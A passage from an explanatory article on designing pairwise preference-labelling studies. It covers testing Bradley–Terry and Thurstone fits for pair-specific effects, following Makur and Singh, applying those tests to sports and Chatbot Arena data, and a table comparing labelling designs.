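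For a fixed number of labels, using more partners with fewer labels each is always better under the formula, down to one label per pair. Two reasons to stop earlier are that each new partner is another answer to read, and that a single label can't show whether a surprising result was noise or a pair-specific effect.

### Testing for pair-specific effects

A lab can check for these effects by testing whether any set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the win rates of all labelled pairs. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out how large a departure must be for such a test to detect it. Their measure of departure is, up to constant factors, the root-mean-square gap between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model.

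They then define a critical threshold, the smallest departure for which some test can keep its worst-case false-alarm rate and miss rate to a combined 50% or less. On a complete comparison graph with n responses and k labels per pair, they prove that this threshold is proportional to

1/√(nk).

A rough argument explains the square root. The labels on one pair give an estimate of that pair's squared gap, with noise proportional to 1/k. Averaging over about n²/2 pairs reduces the noise by a factor proportional to n, so the smallest detectable average squared gap is proportional to 1/(nk), and the threshold is its square root.

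Quadrupling either the number of labels per pair or the number of responses therefore halves the smallest detectable departure, but quadrupling the responses requires more labels. With 13 responses and two labels per pair, the total is 156 labels. Going to eight labels per pair raises it to 624, while going to 52 responses and keeping two labels per pair raises it to 2,652.

The test needs at least two labels per pair to estimate the squared gap between the true win rate and the model's prediction without bias. Suppose the model predicts an even match between A and B, and the pair has two labels. The estimate is +0.25 if the labels agree and −0.25 if they split. If the match is even, each outcome happens half the time and the average is zero. If A wins 80% of the time, the labels agree 68% of the time and the average is 0.09, which is (0.8 − 0.5)².

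The 156-label round robin just meets this minimum, but it has little power. Suppose the true win rates differ from the best Bradley–Terry predictions by 10 percentage points in a typical pair. The 78 estimates then have an expected total of 78 × 0.10² = 0.78. When the model is correct and all matches are even, chance alone gives that total a standard deviation of 2.2, even if we treat the predictions as known. With 20 labels per pair, or 1,560 in all, the standard deviation falls to 0.16, and a total of 0.78 is easy to detect.

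A typical gap of three points would reach two standard deviations only with about 90 labels per pair, or 7,000 in all. Testing the score model can therefore require far more labels than estimating the scores.

### Setting the test's cutoff

The theory gives the rate at which the threshold shrinks but not a usable cutoff for a particular dataset. To get one, Makur and Singh simulate many datasets from the Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of labels on each pair as the real data, and use the 95th percentile of the test statistic across them.

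Their second method reshuffles the real labels, relying on the fact that a circular triad is equally likely in either direction under the Bradley–Terry model. In the example from the start, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 82%. The chance that three labels show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A is 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.18, or about 8%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.82, also about 8%.

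If A really beats C only 70% of the time, the first cycle has a 13.5% chance of occurring and the second has a 7% chance. Reversing cycles found at random in the data removes such an imbalance. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the original data fit the model worse than the reshuffled versions do.

A test can fail even when there are no pair-specific effects. Makur and Singh treat "A against B" and "B against A" as separate matches, so home advantage in sport counts as a departure from the model, as would position bias in a preference dataset. To look for pair-specific effects alone, a lab should show each pair in both orders equally often and combine the results.

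Their tests on sports data illustrate the difficulty. For one-day cricket matches between eight national teams, the statistic exceeded the cutoff for most of the periods they tried, partly because of home advantage. For 15 American football teams, the model fitted well over short periods but failed over longer ones, probably because the teams changed. The model could fail similarly on a chatbot leaderboard if the prompts or voters change.

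### Other curves and sparser graphs

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail a test because its formula for turning score gaps into win rates has the wrong shape. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the test to other formulas. In a generalized Thurstone model, each response has a score, each comparison adds random noise to the scores, and the response with the higher total wins. The chance that response i beats response j is F(s_i − s_j), where s_i and s_j are their scores and the type of noise determines the curve F. A logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a normal curve gives the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

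The choice between these two curves rarely matters much. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 81.8% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 82.3%. If A instead beats C 70% of the time, neither curve fits all three win rates.

The extended test uses half the labels to estimate the scores and the other half to measure the gaps, so the same chance errors don't enter both steps. The main guarantee assumes at least four labels per pair. On a complete graph, the threshold is again proportional to 1/√(nk).

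For a ring, Makur and Singh prove that a threshold proportional to 1/√(nk) is enough, but they can't rule out one as low as 1/√(n²k). These thresholds misleadingly make the ring look at least as sensitive as the round robin, because the distance is divided by the size of the whole table of win rates even though a ring has labels on only n pairs. Measured per labelled pair, the guaranteed threshold for a ring is proportional to 1/√k, so a larger pool doesn't make smaller gaps detectable.

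The only way to check the ring for pair-specific effects is to test whether its 13 log-odds add up to zero. With the 156-label budget, their total has a standard error of at least 2.1. Pair-specific effects of 0.4 each, about 10 percentage points in an even match, would typically add up to only 1.4, so the test would usually miss them. A fixed baseline allows no check for these effects, and no design can test the pairs it omits.

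In the same paper, Makur and Singh ran a test on votes from Chatbot Arena. They started with the language models that appeared most often and added others, repeatedly splitting the votes at random into two halves. About 10% of the splits exceeded the cutoff with few language models, rising to about 60% with 21. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both fitted worse as the pool grew.

This result suggests that one score per model works reasonably well as an approximation for a small pool, but less well for a larger one. A larger pool also gives the test more pairs and can make it sensitive to smaller departures, so the rise to 60% doesn't measure how much the fit worsened. The researchers also kept the two presentation orders separate, so position bias may explain some of the misfit. To judge whether a failure matters, a lab needs the size of the gaps, which the remainders from Jiang and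 colleagues' decomposition provide.

### When the two rankings diverge

Makur and Singh show that Bradley–Terry scores and average win rates can rank responses differently even when the data pass the test. They construct pools in which the two rankings disagree about a pair of responses although the departure from the Bradley–Terry model is only of order 1/√n. With a fixed number of labels per pair, the test's threshold shrinks at the same rate, so a departure large enough to change the order may be too small to detect reliably.

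In this construction, response 1 loses 58% of its comparisons with each member of half the pool and is even with the rest. Response 2 loses nearly every comparison with 8% of the pool and is even with almost everyone else. Both have average win rates of about 46%, and response 2's is very slightly higher, but the Bradley–Terry ranking puts response 1 above response 2. Because nearly all the other pairs are even, the average departure across the whole table shrinks as the pool grows.

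The reversal depends on the scoring method. Each response's score is the share of time a random walk spends there in the long run. At each step, another response is picked at random, and the walk moves there with the probability that it beats the current one. These scores match the true ones up to a constant factor when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but they can differ from maximum-likelihood scores when it doesn't.

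With maximum likelihood, this disagreement can't arise on a balanced round robin, but the theorem from Pukdee and colleagues implies that it can when some pairs have more labels than others. The construction also concerns two responses that are almost tied, so the practical risk is mainly confined to close ranks. A lab with a full round robin can avoid it by ranking directly on average win rates.

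### What each design separates

The table compares the main designs. Judges make forced choices unless a row mentions ratings, and forced choices always leave spillover in the score. The last column gives the number of pairs or screens for n responses before any repeats, with the number for 13 responses in brackets where there is one.

| Design | Effects separated | Effects only averaged | Effects left mixed in | Labels needed |
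|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | Partner strength, but only through the reward network | None | Spillover, pair-specific effects | 1 pair per prompt |
| Best-of-N pair | Partner strength, but only through the reward network | None | Spillover, pair-specific effects | 1 pair kept per prompt, after up to N − 1 comparisons |
| One ranked set | Partner strength, as far as the order shows it | None | Spillover, pair-specific effects | 1 screen per prompt |
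| Round robin, forced choices | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, over all partners | Spillover | n(n − 1)/2 pairs (78) |
| Round robin, both responses rated | Partner strength, spillover | Pair-specific effects, over all partners | None, if the effects add up | n(n − 1)/2 pairs (78), with two ratings each |
| Balanced blocks of k | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, over all partners | Spillover, a response's influence on other pairs on its screen | At least n(n − 1)/(k(k − 1)) screens (13 with k = 4) |
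| Partial round robin, s partners each | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, over s partners | Spillover | ns/2 pairs (39 with s = 6) |
| Random draws | Partner strength, if the scoring adjusts for it | Pair-specific effects, over the partners drawn | Spillover | About ns/2 pairs for s partners each |
| Fixed baseline | Partner strength | None | Spillover, pair-specific effects with the baseline | n − 1 pairs (12) |
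| Ring | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, over two partners | Spillover | n pairs (13) |
| Swiss pairing and other close matching | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, mostly over similar partners | Spillover, effects that similar partners share | About n/2 pairs per round (24 in four rounds) |
| Uneven sampling with reweighting | Partner strength | Pair-specific effects, evenly if every pair sometimes comes up | Spillover | Some labels on every pair (78) |
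| Active choice of response, random partner | None | Partner strength, pair-specific effects | Spillover | Proportional to Σ 1/Δ², times a logarithmic factor |
| Active choice of the whole pair | Partner strength, if the score model is correct | Pair-specific effects, only if responses meet several partners | Spillover, most pair-specific effects | No fixed number; depends on the model and the stopping rule |
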